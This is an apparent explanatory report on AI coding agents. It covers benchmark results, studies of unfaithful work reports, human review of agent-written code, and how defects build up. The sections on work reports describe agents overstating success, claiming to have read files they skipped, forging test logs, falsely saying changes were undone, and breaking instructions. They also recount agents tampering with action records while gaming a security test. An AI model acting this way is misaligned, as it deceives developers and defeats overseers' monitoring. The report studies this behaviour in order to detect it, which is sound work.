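METR's comparison stops at Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is several generations old. For newer models, the closest evidence comes from FrontierCode, where the maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the grading criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch scores the weighted total of the criteria it meets, including both the blockers and lesser criteria such as style.

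One sample task asks for a single function through which a program prints all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly. Users would see the same text, but if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line of each long warning would go there. The code failed a blocker, although it would have passed a test that compared the printed text.

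In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score on the first version of FrontierCode, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition then revised the benchmark, so those figures are not comparable with later ones. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives October results for newer models on two later versions:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
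| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

These scores are not merge rates. No patch can score more than 100%, so a score of 45.5% means that Opus 5.5 cleared every blocker in at least 45.5% of its attempts, and probably in more. The tasks are also far harder than METR's, where the human patches changed about 17 lines on average. The reference solutions in version 2.0 have 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and the steep drop for Grok and Gemini suggests that agents differ most on large changes.

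Newer models are clearly better than the ones METR tested, since they now attempt work that those models could not have done. The gap between passing tests and producing a mergeable change has probably narrowed on small fixes, but nobody has repeated METR's experiment to measure it. On large changes, even the best models still often fall short of what maintainers want. Cognition has a commercial interest in this subject and uses AI models to grade some of the criteria, so an independent repeat with human maintainers would be more convincing.

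Models of similar strength can also succeed on different tasks. In July 2026, Snorkel AI (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had tied on its Senior SWE-Bench, each with 33 of what it calls "tasteful" solutions. All three produced such solutions on only 13 of the same tasks, while at least one did so on 55. A team therefore can't tell from a model's overall score which of its patches need the closest reading.

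## How often do agents report work as done when it is not?

When an agent finishes a task, it usually writes a work report, its own account of what it changed, checked and completed. The agent that built the invoice export might write that customers can now download their invoices and that all the tests pass. The tests do pass, but customers get an empty file. A developer who did not watch the agent work and has no time to read the code may have to decide whether to merge it based only on this report.

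Later agents rely on these reports too. A long job can take several sessions, and an agent that starts a session with no memory of the last one depends on notes about what is done. If the notes list the export as finished, the next agent may add a monthly email that sends the file to the customer's accountant, who will then receive empty files as well.

### A database repair that ran no commands

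*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from SWE-chat, a public collection of logged conversations between developers and coding agents. A user's program kept failing because tables were missing from its database. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before the rest of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only after the user complained, and found that it discarded every command it was meant to run.

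This simplified version has the same fault:

```python
for chunk in schema_file.split(";"):
    if chunk.strip().startswith("--"):
        continue
    database.run(chunk)
```

The file contains commands in SQL, the usual language for databases, where two hyphens mark a comment. The loop divides the file into chunks and skips any chunk that begins with a comment, even if a command follows. Every command in this file had a comment above it, so the loop skipped them all. It raised no exception because no command ran.

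The agent had edited the code, as it reported, but the edit did not have the effect the agent claimed. Yang and colleagues call a report unfaithful if it contains a claim that the agent's records contradict or do not support. An unfaithful claim can therefore be true, for example if an agent reports that tests pass without running them and the tests would in fact pass. An agent that fails at a task can still write a faithful report by admitting the failure.

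### Unfaithful claims in 37% of sampled reports

Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 agent reports they classified, or 37.24%. Of those 162, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. To collect the reports, they picked 500 SWE-chat sessions at random, took one report from each where they could, and removed those that were outside the study's scope or too unclear to classify. One researcher compared the claims in each remaining report with the earlier conversation and the record of the agent's actions, and another checked the result.

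A single wrong number in an otherwise accurate report was enough to count toward the 37%, so the figure is not the share of tasks left unfinished. But the researchers did not count claims they could not confirm or refute from the records, so they probably missed some unfaithful ones. Yang and colleagues apply the figure only to their sample, not to all of SWE-chat. The developers in SWE-chat chose to publish their logs, and their projects may differ from a company's private code.

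To see what goes wrong in more detail, the researchers studied a separate set of 339 claims that the agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. They also compared each claim with the records, which matters because an agent may agree with a user who is mistaken.

| Type of unfaithful claim | Share of the 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reports that a new dropdown is in place, but the page still has plain text boxes |
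| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent adds four items to a list of six and reports a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent blames one audio component for silence without ruling out the others |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent places its fix in a pull request that had merged before the fix existed |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit two types. Overstated success may make up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims than of this set, which contains only claims that somebody noticed. A user who tries a broken feature soon discovers that it doesn't work, but may never find out that an explanation was wrong.

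Many of the overstatements came with real progress. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to GitHub and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the project's main repository, and the pull request was linked to a contributor's separate copy, so the change never reached the pull request. In another, an agent tested a plugin against a mock of its host program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds and the agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it.

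Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took very long. These figures are only a rough measure of the time lost to a false report, because they include finishing the work, which the user would have needed anyway, and leave out the time the user spent reading, testing and typing. They also cover only false claims that somebody caught, and an uncaught one could do much more harm.

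### Why another study found 1.7%

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) found a far lower rate in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. Of 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents, 406 (1.7%) had descriptions that clearly did not match the code.

They used a formula to find the mismatches:

s = 0.3a + 0.4f + 0.3t

Each part runs from 0 to 1. The value a measures whether the length of the description suits the size of the change, f whether the change includes the kinds of file that the description mentions, and t whether the wording fits the type of task. Gong and colleagues counted a score below 0.61 as a clear mismatch. For example, a description might mention new tests when the change contains no test files. If f is 0 and the other two parts are 1, the score is 0.6, just below the cutoff.

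People then sorted 432 pull requests with partial or clear mismatches by the type of mismatch. The most common type, at 45.4%, was a description of changes that the agent had not made. The next most common were descriptions that left out significant changes (22.0%) and descriptions that contained only generic or placeholder text (18.8%).

Projects accepted 28.3% of the clearly mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. The acceptance rate for the mismatched ones was therefore about 65% lower in relative terms. The paper's figure of "51.7% lower" is the gap in percentage points.

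Most of that gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests. Projects accepted only eight of those 234. For the other four agents combined, the acceptance rate works out to about 62% with a clear mismatch and 82% without one, a gap of 20 points.

Some of Copilot's pull requests may have been unfinished drafts. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty changes, the marker "[WIP]" (work in progress), and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A description of a plan is not a false report of finished work, even if the agent never carries out the plan. Gong and colleagues didn't count the drafts, so it is unclear how many of the 406 were drafts. If all of Copilot's were, the rate for the remaining agents would be 0.8%.

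Gong and colleagues' 1.7% and Yang and colleagues' 37% can both be right because they measure different things. Yang and colleagues checked each claim against a record of everything the agent did, and one unfaithful claim was enough to count toward the 37%. Gong and colleagues gave each description one score for its overall resemblance to the change, and treated partial mismatches as matches. For the change in the "Done" report above, a description could have matched the code perfectly even though the claim to have delivered it was false.

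In a validation sample of 600 pull requests that people had labelled, the formula also missed almost half of the clear mismatches it was designed to find (recall 0.548), and about a quarter of its alarms were false (precision 0.742). Correcting for both errors would raise the estimate only to about 2.4%, and that figure is rough because the sample was not a simple random one. Most of the difference between the two studies' results must therefore come from what they counted, though they also covered different agents and periods.

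### A rising share of users' complaints

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search 20,574 sessions for episodes where the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or wanted and the developer pushed back. They found 16,118 episodes, 22.58% of which involved an agent misreporting its own work. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of the episodes to be genuine.

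In one example, a developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent reported that all ten items were complete. When the developer then tried to add an extra IP address, the program failed because the database had no column for it.

The share of episodes that involved misreporting rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but episodes of all kinds became less frequent, so the rise does not necessarily mean that agents misreported more often. For example, if developers object 100 times in one month and 70 times in a later month, and 20 of the objections in each month are to false reports, the share rises from 20% to 29% even though the number of false reports is the same.

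Even the rise in misreporting's share of episodes is uncertain. Misreporting made up 26.66% of episodes in command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate larger jobs, and 20.36% in code editors. Command-line sessions became more common later in the study, which would raise the overall share even if nothing changed within either group. When Tang and colleagues analysed the groups separately, the share rose in both, but neither increase was statistically significant.

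These data also overlap with those of the 37% study. SWE-chat supplied 5,785 of Tang and colleagues' sessions, and Yang and colleagues drew their 339 admitted claims from episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled. The two papers therefore don't independently confirm each other.

### Claiming to have read every file

Logs from real projects are often open to interpretation. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran a more clear-cut test in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review a set of files, for example to decide whether a payments service was ready for release, and to explain how they had scoped the review. A program then checked whether text from each file had reached the agent. The test was lenient, since a single line counted as reading the file, and every set of files was small enough for the model to take in at once.

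In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. It claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, did not mention the unread files in another 27.5%, and disclosed them in the remaining fifth. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. But these rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary work. The researchers made the file collections large and scattered the evidence, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce false claims.

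Newer models do much better on a different test. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic asked its models to summarise a coding session in which tests failed and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 did so 4.6% of the time. But in Smyth and colleagues' test, Fable 5 misled the user in 40 of the 53 runs where it left files unread.

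The likely reason is that the problem is easier to see in some tasks than in others. When a test fails, the session contains an error message that the model only has to repeat. An unread file produces no message, so the agent has to compare the list of files with those it opened. A model could have learned to admit failures it has seen without learning to look for work it skipped.

Agents' admissions of failure seem to be more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer short of time should start with the reports that claim success.

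### False statements and intent to deceive

Some researchers describe false reports in language that suggests lying. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 problem reports that users had filed on GitHub about AI coding tools. Each failure could have more than one label. They labelled 86 "deception", meaning that the agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had. They labelled 53 "fabrication", which also required forged evidence, such as an invented test log. In 50, the agent presented an unsafe or unverified solution with great confidence.

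In one incident, a developer told an agent to add new code without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the program would not start. When the developer objected, the agent said it had undone the change, but the change was still there.

Al Hasan and Biswas state that their labels describe what the agents wrote and do not imply intent. That caution is right, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false and wants to mislead. In the database case, nothing suggests that the agent had noticed the skipped commands before it made its claim. The 547 incidents also can't show how often agents make false claims, because users report failures but seldom report sessions that went well.

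An agent's confession is also weak evidence of intent. After one agent invented a history of code changes to explain a crash, it wrote, "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it." But it wrote this afterwards, in reply to an angry user, and the explanation could be as unreliable as the original report.

A few unusual cases offer better evidence of deliberate concealment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to game a security test. Some expected the scorer to read the records of their actions and tried out ways to tamper with those records. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of about 1,300 records showed clear evidence of forged actions. By contrast, Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no long-term strategic deception, although the model was more willing than other recent Claude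 models to assert things it knew to be false when instructed to.

Whether an agent has overlooked something or is trying to hide it affects which of a reviewer's checks will work. The agent's records will usually show an oversight, but if it is trying to hide something, the records may be false too.

### Why agents overstate success

Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code and confident completion more than honest reporting, which is harder to measure. This resembles the training explanation for fallbacks. Suppose an AI judge used in training rewards 50% of false claims of success but 10% of honest admissions of failure. A model that can't finish a task is then five times as likely to earn a reward by claiming success as by admitting failure.

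Some AI judges favour confident language. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gave five of them records of customer-service tasks, such as issuing a refund, where a database showed whether the agent had succeeded. The judges rated confident claims as more complete than admissions of failure, regardless of the outcome. The best setup, in which Advani removed the agent's closing message, would tell a false claim of success from a real success about 64% of the time when shown one of each, compared with 50% for guessing.

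These judges are now old, and the study doesn't show that any company uses such judges to train coding agents. But Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful during training. OpenAI responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. That can't have solved the problem completely, because the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of the runs where they left files unread.

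Smyth and colleagues also consider an explanation that doesn't depend on graders being fooled. The training tasks may have been so easy that the model nearly always finished them, so "done" was nearly always true. The model would then not have learned the difference between finishing a task and saying it had, and this would become a problem only on longer tasks. Letting graders read the full records would help if they had been rewarding false claims, but it would do little if the model rarely made such claims in training. In that case, developers would need to add harder tasks.

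An agent can also pass on another agent's mistake. Large jobs often involve subagents, which each do part of the work and return a summary. In a further experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required some agents to use subagents and forbade others from using them. Agents that used subagents were more likely to cover every file. When agents did miss files, the Claude models misled the user more often if they had used subagents than if they had worked alone, while the GPT models misled the user nearly every time either way.

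False claims may be rarer where someone else can check the result. In Advani's data, false claims made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome independently. The comparison includes only one telecom setting, with 15 false claims, so other differences between the tasks could explain the gap.

### Checking reports automatically

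Yang and colleagues built a tool called FaithDetector to find unfaithful claims. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model and needs the complete work report and a record of the preceding conversation, agent actions and results. It picks out the claims it can check, compares them with the record, and labels each one faithful or unfaithful, with evidence. The types of unfaithful claim from the earlier analysis guide the search.

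The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports, using their own labels as the correct answers. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 421 of 484 | 289 of 484 |
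| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 42 of 1,872 | 78 of 1,872 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

An F1 score combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of real cases found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

FaithDetector flagged 463 claims as unfaithful, and 421 of them were (90.9% precision). It caught 421 of the 484 unfaithful claims (87.0% recall) and missed the other 13%. Its F1 was 88.9% for unfaithful claims and 97.2% for faithful ones, and the headline figure of 93% is the average of the two (macro-F1). The headline figure is therefore slightly better than the tool's performance on unfaithful claims, which matter most.

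This is still a strong result, and much better than the performance of Advani's judges might suggest. The newer model is probably part of the reason, since it did fairly well even with the simple question. Checking one claim at a time is also a narrower job than deciding whether a whole task succeeded.

FaithDetector's main practical limit is that it needs the agent's records. A maintainer who receives a pull request from a stranger usually gets a description and a diff, and can't see which commands the agent ran. Companies may have these records for their own agents, but Yang and colleagues tested it only on sessions from public projects. They also left out claims that their own researchers couldn't settle, which may be the hardest for a tool too. The same team defined the types of error, labelled the reports and built the detector, so a test by outsiders would be more convincing.

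Faithful claims can also describe broken software. If an agent truthfully reports that its tests pass, FaithDetector should accept the claim even when those tests miss a broken feature. A forged record could mislead FaithDetector. If developers used its verdicts as a training reward, models might learn to write claims that escape detection, a risk the researchers raise.

The tool raised 463 alarms on the 409 reports, and about one in eleven of them was false. In one false alarm, the tool flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards. The command normally creates that file, and the researchers accepted the claim. Someone who knows the software well enough still has to judge such cases, but checking one claim against the evidence should take less time than reading the whole change.

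## What do human reviewers catch, and what do they let through?

A reviewer who reads the code instead of relying on the agent's report will still find only some of the faults in the code. Researchers studied how many and what kinds of faults reviewers find long before coding agents existed.

### Size and speed

The best-known figures come from a study of code reviews at the networking company Cisco, published by SmartBear, which sells review software. Reviewers found fewer defects per line as changes got longer, according to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, which calls 200 lines a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum.

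Reading speed mattered in a similar way. Conley, who blogged about the study, quotes its finding that reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour were better than average at uncovering defects. Above 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. They also became much less effective after about an hour. At 400 lines an hour, a thousand-line change from an agent would take two and a half hours, or three sittings.

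These limits are less firm than they look, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Suppose a reviewer finds two defects in a 100-line change and four in a 400-line change. The rate of defects found falls from 20 per thousand lines to 10. Perhaps the reviewer got tired and missed half the defects in the longer change, or perhaps it was mostly simple code with fewer to find. The link with speed may also exist partly because finding defects slows a review, since the reviewer has to stop and write each one up. It is very plausible that people miss more in long, hurried reviews, but the study can't show that attention fails at 400 lines.

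### Most fixes are not bug fixes

In the Microsoft survey by Bacchelli and Bird, more programmers ranked finding defects first than any other reason for review. But Beller and colleagues, cited in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), found that most changes prompted by review made the code easier to maintain, for example by improving its structure or documentation. Only a minority corrected what the code did. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reaches the same conclusion from a wider set of studies, and lists code improvement, understanding and social interaction as the most frequent topics of review comments.

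Reviewers aren't necessarily missing most bugs, since code that has already passed its tests may have few bugs left and plenty of unclear names. But a long list of comments is weak evidence that anyone checked whether the code works. A reviewer could leave six good comments on the invoice export, all about naming and layout, and still approve a button that produces an empty file.

### What the reviewer of agent code can't see

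Reviewers used to be able to take vague names and leftover notes in a colleague's change as a sign that the logic might have been rushed too. Agents write tidy code whether or not the logic is right. In LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026), Pete Hodgson, head of technology at the consultancy Tribe AI, says that bugs are harder to find "because everything looks so thorough and professional".

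*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* builds a theory of review from blog posts and Reddit threads. The programmers it quotes react to polished AI code in opposite ways. Some describe senior engineers approving code because it looks idiomatic. Another treats AI code like the work of an overconfident junior and reads every line "like it's a puzzle". The theory includes both reactions, but it is based on opinions, so we can't tell from it which is more common.

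The reviewer may also have nobody to ask about an agent's change. The person who submitted it may never have read it, and any explanation from a new agent session would be a guess based on the code and any notes. A game developer told Khojah and colleagues that a strangely complex function probably had a reason behind it if a person wrote it, but just looked strange if an AI model did.

A diff makes some faults harder still to find, because it shows the changed lines and usually only a few lines around them. Here is how the shop's duplicated tax rule would appear:

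```diff
+def renewal_charge(fee):
+    return fee * 1.2
```

These two lines are fine by themselves. The existing `add_tax` function is in a file that the agent did not change, so it is not in the diff, and the reviewer has to remember it or search for it. A fallback is easier to see but hard to judge. The diff for `get_balance` would include the line that returns 0, but not the nightly program that charges £5 to accounts with low balances. Missing code is even harder to catch, because if an agent leaves a button unconnected to its function, there is no line for the reviewer to notice.

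People often check agents' work in ways that are unlikely to find silent defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants worked with an agent whose output contained such defects. In 23 of 71 attempts, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to "check" its solution. These checks can find a defect by luck, but an example that passed the first time will usually pass again.

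### Does it help to know that AI wrote the code?

Reviewers could make up for some of this by reading AI-written code more carefully, but they can't reliably identify it by looking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 laboratory study in which 28 participants could not reliably recognise machine-generated code without help.

Several experiments have tested whether labelling code as AI-generated helps reviewers. Khojah and colleagues asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four short Python files while a camera tracked their eyes. People had written all the code before AI coding tools became common. The researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated and swapped the labels between participants, so any difference came from the label.

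Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by about 5 seconds for a six-line passage that normally took 15 seconds, and by about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex 25-line passage. The label didn't change the length of their eye movements, which tend to be short when people read closely and long when they skim. Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time but were no more thorough, although many said they had been.

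That conclusion is a little too strong. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the participants found. They also cite another study in which people who looked at buggy code for longer found more bugs, so the extra seconds may have been useful.

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed code revision, which was correct for some participants and incorrect for others. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Labelling the revision as AI-written or human-written had no detectable effect. If complexity has the same effect on whole pull requests, reviewers will be least reliable on complex changes, which need review most.

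In an experiment at Microsoft, labelling code as AI-assisted also had no effect on reviewers' opinions of it. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that 447 engineers each reviewed four snippets, three of which contained planted bugs. The page stated the author's job level and whether the author had used AI. Disclosing AI use changed neither the ratings nor the number of comments, though some participants may not have noticed the disclosure, which was part of a short commit message.

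The engineers did rate the same code as better and more secure when it was attributed to a principal engineer than when it was attributed to an engineer at the lowest level. The difference in overall code ratings was small, roughly 0.15 standard deviations. Still, if a senior engineer submits an agent's code without reading it, reviewers may assume that it was carefully checked.

Some participants left no comments, even on snippets with planted bugs, so partway through the study Butler and colleagues began requiring at least one comment per review. An engineer can notice a bug without commenting on it, particularly in an experiment with nothing at stake, so the number of comments doesn't measure how many bugs participants noticed. None of these three experiments measured what share of defects reviewers find in real agent-written code.

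Practitioners report a much stronger reaction to AI authorship than the experiments found. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, with matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Would block approval if still uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would accept their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
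| Would pause the review if ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

These answers describe what people believe they do, and asking about the two kinds of pull request side by side invites different answers. Khojah's participants also overstated how much they had changed the way they read code. But the concern about ownership deserves attention, because an "AI-generated" label doesn't identify who can answer the reviewer's questions about the change. The labels in Khojah's experiment included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used it. Some compared the code with the prompt, which helped them recover a little of the missing intent.

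### Sonar's 96% and 48%

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) found that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code, yet only 48% always check it. Sonar, which sells code-analysis tools, surveyed 1,149 developers in October 2025, all of whom had used AI at work in the past year.

The 96% figure covers everyone who did not "completely agree" that they trust AI code to be functionally correct, including people who somewhat agreed and people with no view either way. Few careful programmers would completely agree with the same statement about their colleagues' code or their own.

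The 48% has the same problem. It is the share of respondents who "completely agree" that they always check AI-assisted code before committing it. Another 27% somewhat agreed, so three quarters agreed at least somewhat. Someone who reads every important change but skips the occasional spelling correction could honestly choose "somewhat". Sonar also asked respondents about checking their own work, before a colleague reviews it. We therefore can't tell from the survey how much code gets merged unread.

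In one survey, a quarter of respondents didn't agree even somewhat that they always check code before submitting it, which is some evidence that developers often submit unchecked code. Most respondents (61%) agreed that AI often produces code that "looks correct but isn't reliable". Reviewing AI code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's for 38% of respondents and less for 27%.

### How much agent code gets merged without review?

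GitHub's records offer a more direct measure. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. They found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. That figure includes pull requests that nobody merged, so it isn't the share of agents' code that reached users unreviewed.

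The comparison with people also changes when it is limited to projects with both kinds of pull request. In those projects, 28.9% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 34.5% of people's. Many of the recorded reviews came from AI tools, but the rates of human review were similar. Duma and colleagues found that at least one person reviewed 30.1% of the agents' pull requests in these projects and 30.8% of the people's. The high overall figure seems to come largely from which projects use agents, and much less from reviewers treating agents' code differently.

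About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests told an AI tool to do something, such as fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% of human comments on people's pull requests. The remaining comments included real criticism, but also "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me).

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* covers only merged pull requests and separates reviews by whether anyone other than the author took part. For an agent's pull request, "author" means the developer who set the agent to work. The figures are averages across projects over the whole study period, so they differ from the monthly rates given earlier.

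| People recorded in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agents' code gets less independent review than people's depends on who counts as the author. If the agent does, the developer who gave it the task counts as an independent reviewer, and someone other than the author looked at 65.5% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 48.0% of the people's. If the agent is only a tool and the developer is the author, the agents' figure drops to 25.4%.

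The second view is better for most purposes. The developer who asked for a feature knows what it should do, but may share the agent's misunderstanding, and their approval doesn't spread knowledge of the code to anyone else. Their review is still better than none, provided they read the code.

GitHub can't record whether anyone read a change. A developer might read every line in an editor, discuss the change with a colleague and merge it without leaving a comment, and it would count as unreviewed. Typing "lgtm" ("looks good to me") after ten seconds would count as a review. The share of changes with no recorded review could therefore be higher or lower than the share that nobody read.

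Merging a change without revision is an equally uncertain sign, because some changes are presumably right the first time. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, found that 54.9% of merged agent pull requests had a single commit and no later revisions, compared with 58.5% of human ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Has review become a rubber stamp?

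Many programmers believe that overloaded reviewers have started approving agents' changes without properly reading them. The strongest support comes from Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, who followed 400 people as they repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub during 2025. They split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. (Most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict.)

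Yu and colleagues also divided the reviews into ten groups by how many the reviewer had already done. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the least experienced group to 42.4% in the most experienced, and the average number of comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Pull requests did not get smaller. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

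Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers got used to agents and stopped looking closely. Another possible explanation is that the agents improved, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality over time. But they argue that the drop in comments favours habituation, because reviewers who had only come to trust the code would have kept inspecting it as carefully.

But comments would fall anyway if better code led to more approvals, because reviewers have less to say about code they approve. In the extreme case where reviewers never comment on particular lines when they approve, and otherwise comment as much as before, the rise in approvals would reduce the average from 1.01 comments to 1.01 × 57.6/72.1, or 0.81. The observed average was 0.79. Reviewers do sometimes comment when they approve, so the true effect must be smaller, but it could explain a good part of the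 decline without anyone becoming less careful.

Yu and colleagues also report that approval rose with a reviewer's experience but hardly rose with the calendar date. A follow-up paper, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), repeats this analysis with the same result. This finding counts somewhat against the idea that better agents explain the trend, but reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. Experienced reviewers could also be better at choosing tasks that agents do well, since some of them probably assigned the tasks themselves.

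The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which fits a growing backlog. The increase doesn't show that the backlog caused the approvals, and the paper found no significant link between how long a review took to arrive and whether it was an approval.

Other evidence points the other way. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, reviewers left more comments on each pull request and requested changes more often after agents came into use. Open-source projects also became less likely to merge agents' code without a recorded review.

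These results can all be true because the reviewers worked under different conditions. Yu's reviewers worked on public projects in early 2025, and some handled 50 or more agent pull requests each. The firms' reviewers were paid employees, usually familiar with the code, whose employers gave them more time for review. Overload probably does lead some people to approve changes they have barely read, but the evidence doesn't show that this is typical at firms, where the more visible problem has been delay.

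More comments and more rounds of review don't guarantee that reviewers catch a larger share of faults. If agents' code contains more faults, a reviewer can find and comment on more of them, and so seem more thorough, while also letting more through to users. For example, a reviewer who catches 60% of faults will find 6 and miss 4 if there are 10, but find 12 and miss 8 if there are 20.

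## Does unchecked code build up and cause more failures?

The problems caused by faults that reviewers miss may grow in proportion to the amount of code, so that writing a third more code leads to a third more of them. A stronger claim is that each unchecked change makes the next one more likely to go wrong, so problems grow faster than the code.

### Three feedback loops

The stronger claim rests on three loops, and each predicts something that researchers could look for.

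| Loop | How it would feed itself | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | A larger codebase makes existing functions harder to find, so agents write more duplicates, which make it larger still | Duplicated code grows faster than the codebase |
| Lost familiarity | Fewer people know each part, so reviews slow down, people skim, and even fewer learn the code | Reviews of similar changes keep getting slower, and repairs take longer |
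| Hidden faults | Fallbacks hide faults, so fewer people repair them, and later code relies on the wrong results | Silent faults outlast loud ones |

Faults can build up without any of these loops. Suppose a team merges c = 100 changes a month, each change adds an average of f = 0.2 faults, and every month the team repairs a share r = 10% of the outstanding faults. The backlog D levels off when new faults equal repairs (cf = rD), which happens at 200 faults. With 36% more changes, it levels off at 272, also 36% higher.

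Now suppose each outstanding fault makes later changes slightly riskier, by adding k = 0.0005 to the average number of faults per change. The balance becomes c(f + kD) = rD, which gives

D = cf / (r − ck)

At 100 changes a month, the backlog levels off at 400. At 136 changes, it levels off at 850, so a 36% increase in changes more than doubles the backlog. At 200 changes, ck equals r and the backlog never levels off. A team could therefore have a feedback loop for years and see its backlog grow without limit only after its agents sped up.

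The duplication loop would mainly raise k, and hidden faults would mainly lower r. Lost familiarity could do both. Nobody has measured k or r for a real team, but several studies have followed projects over time.

### Projects that adopted AI tools

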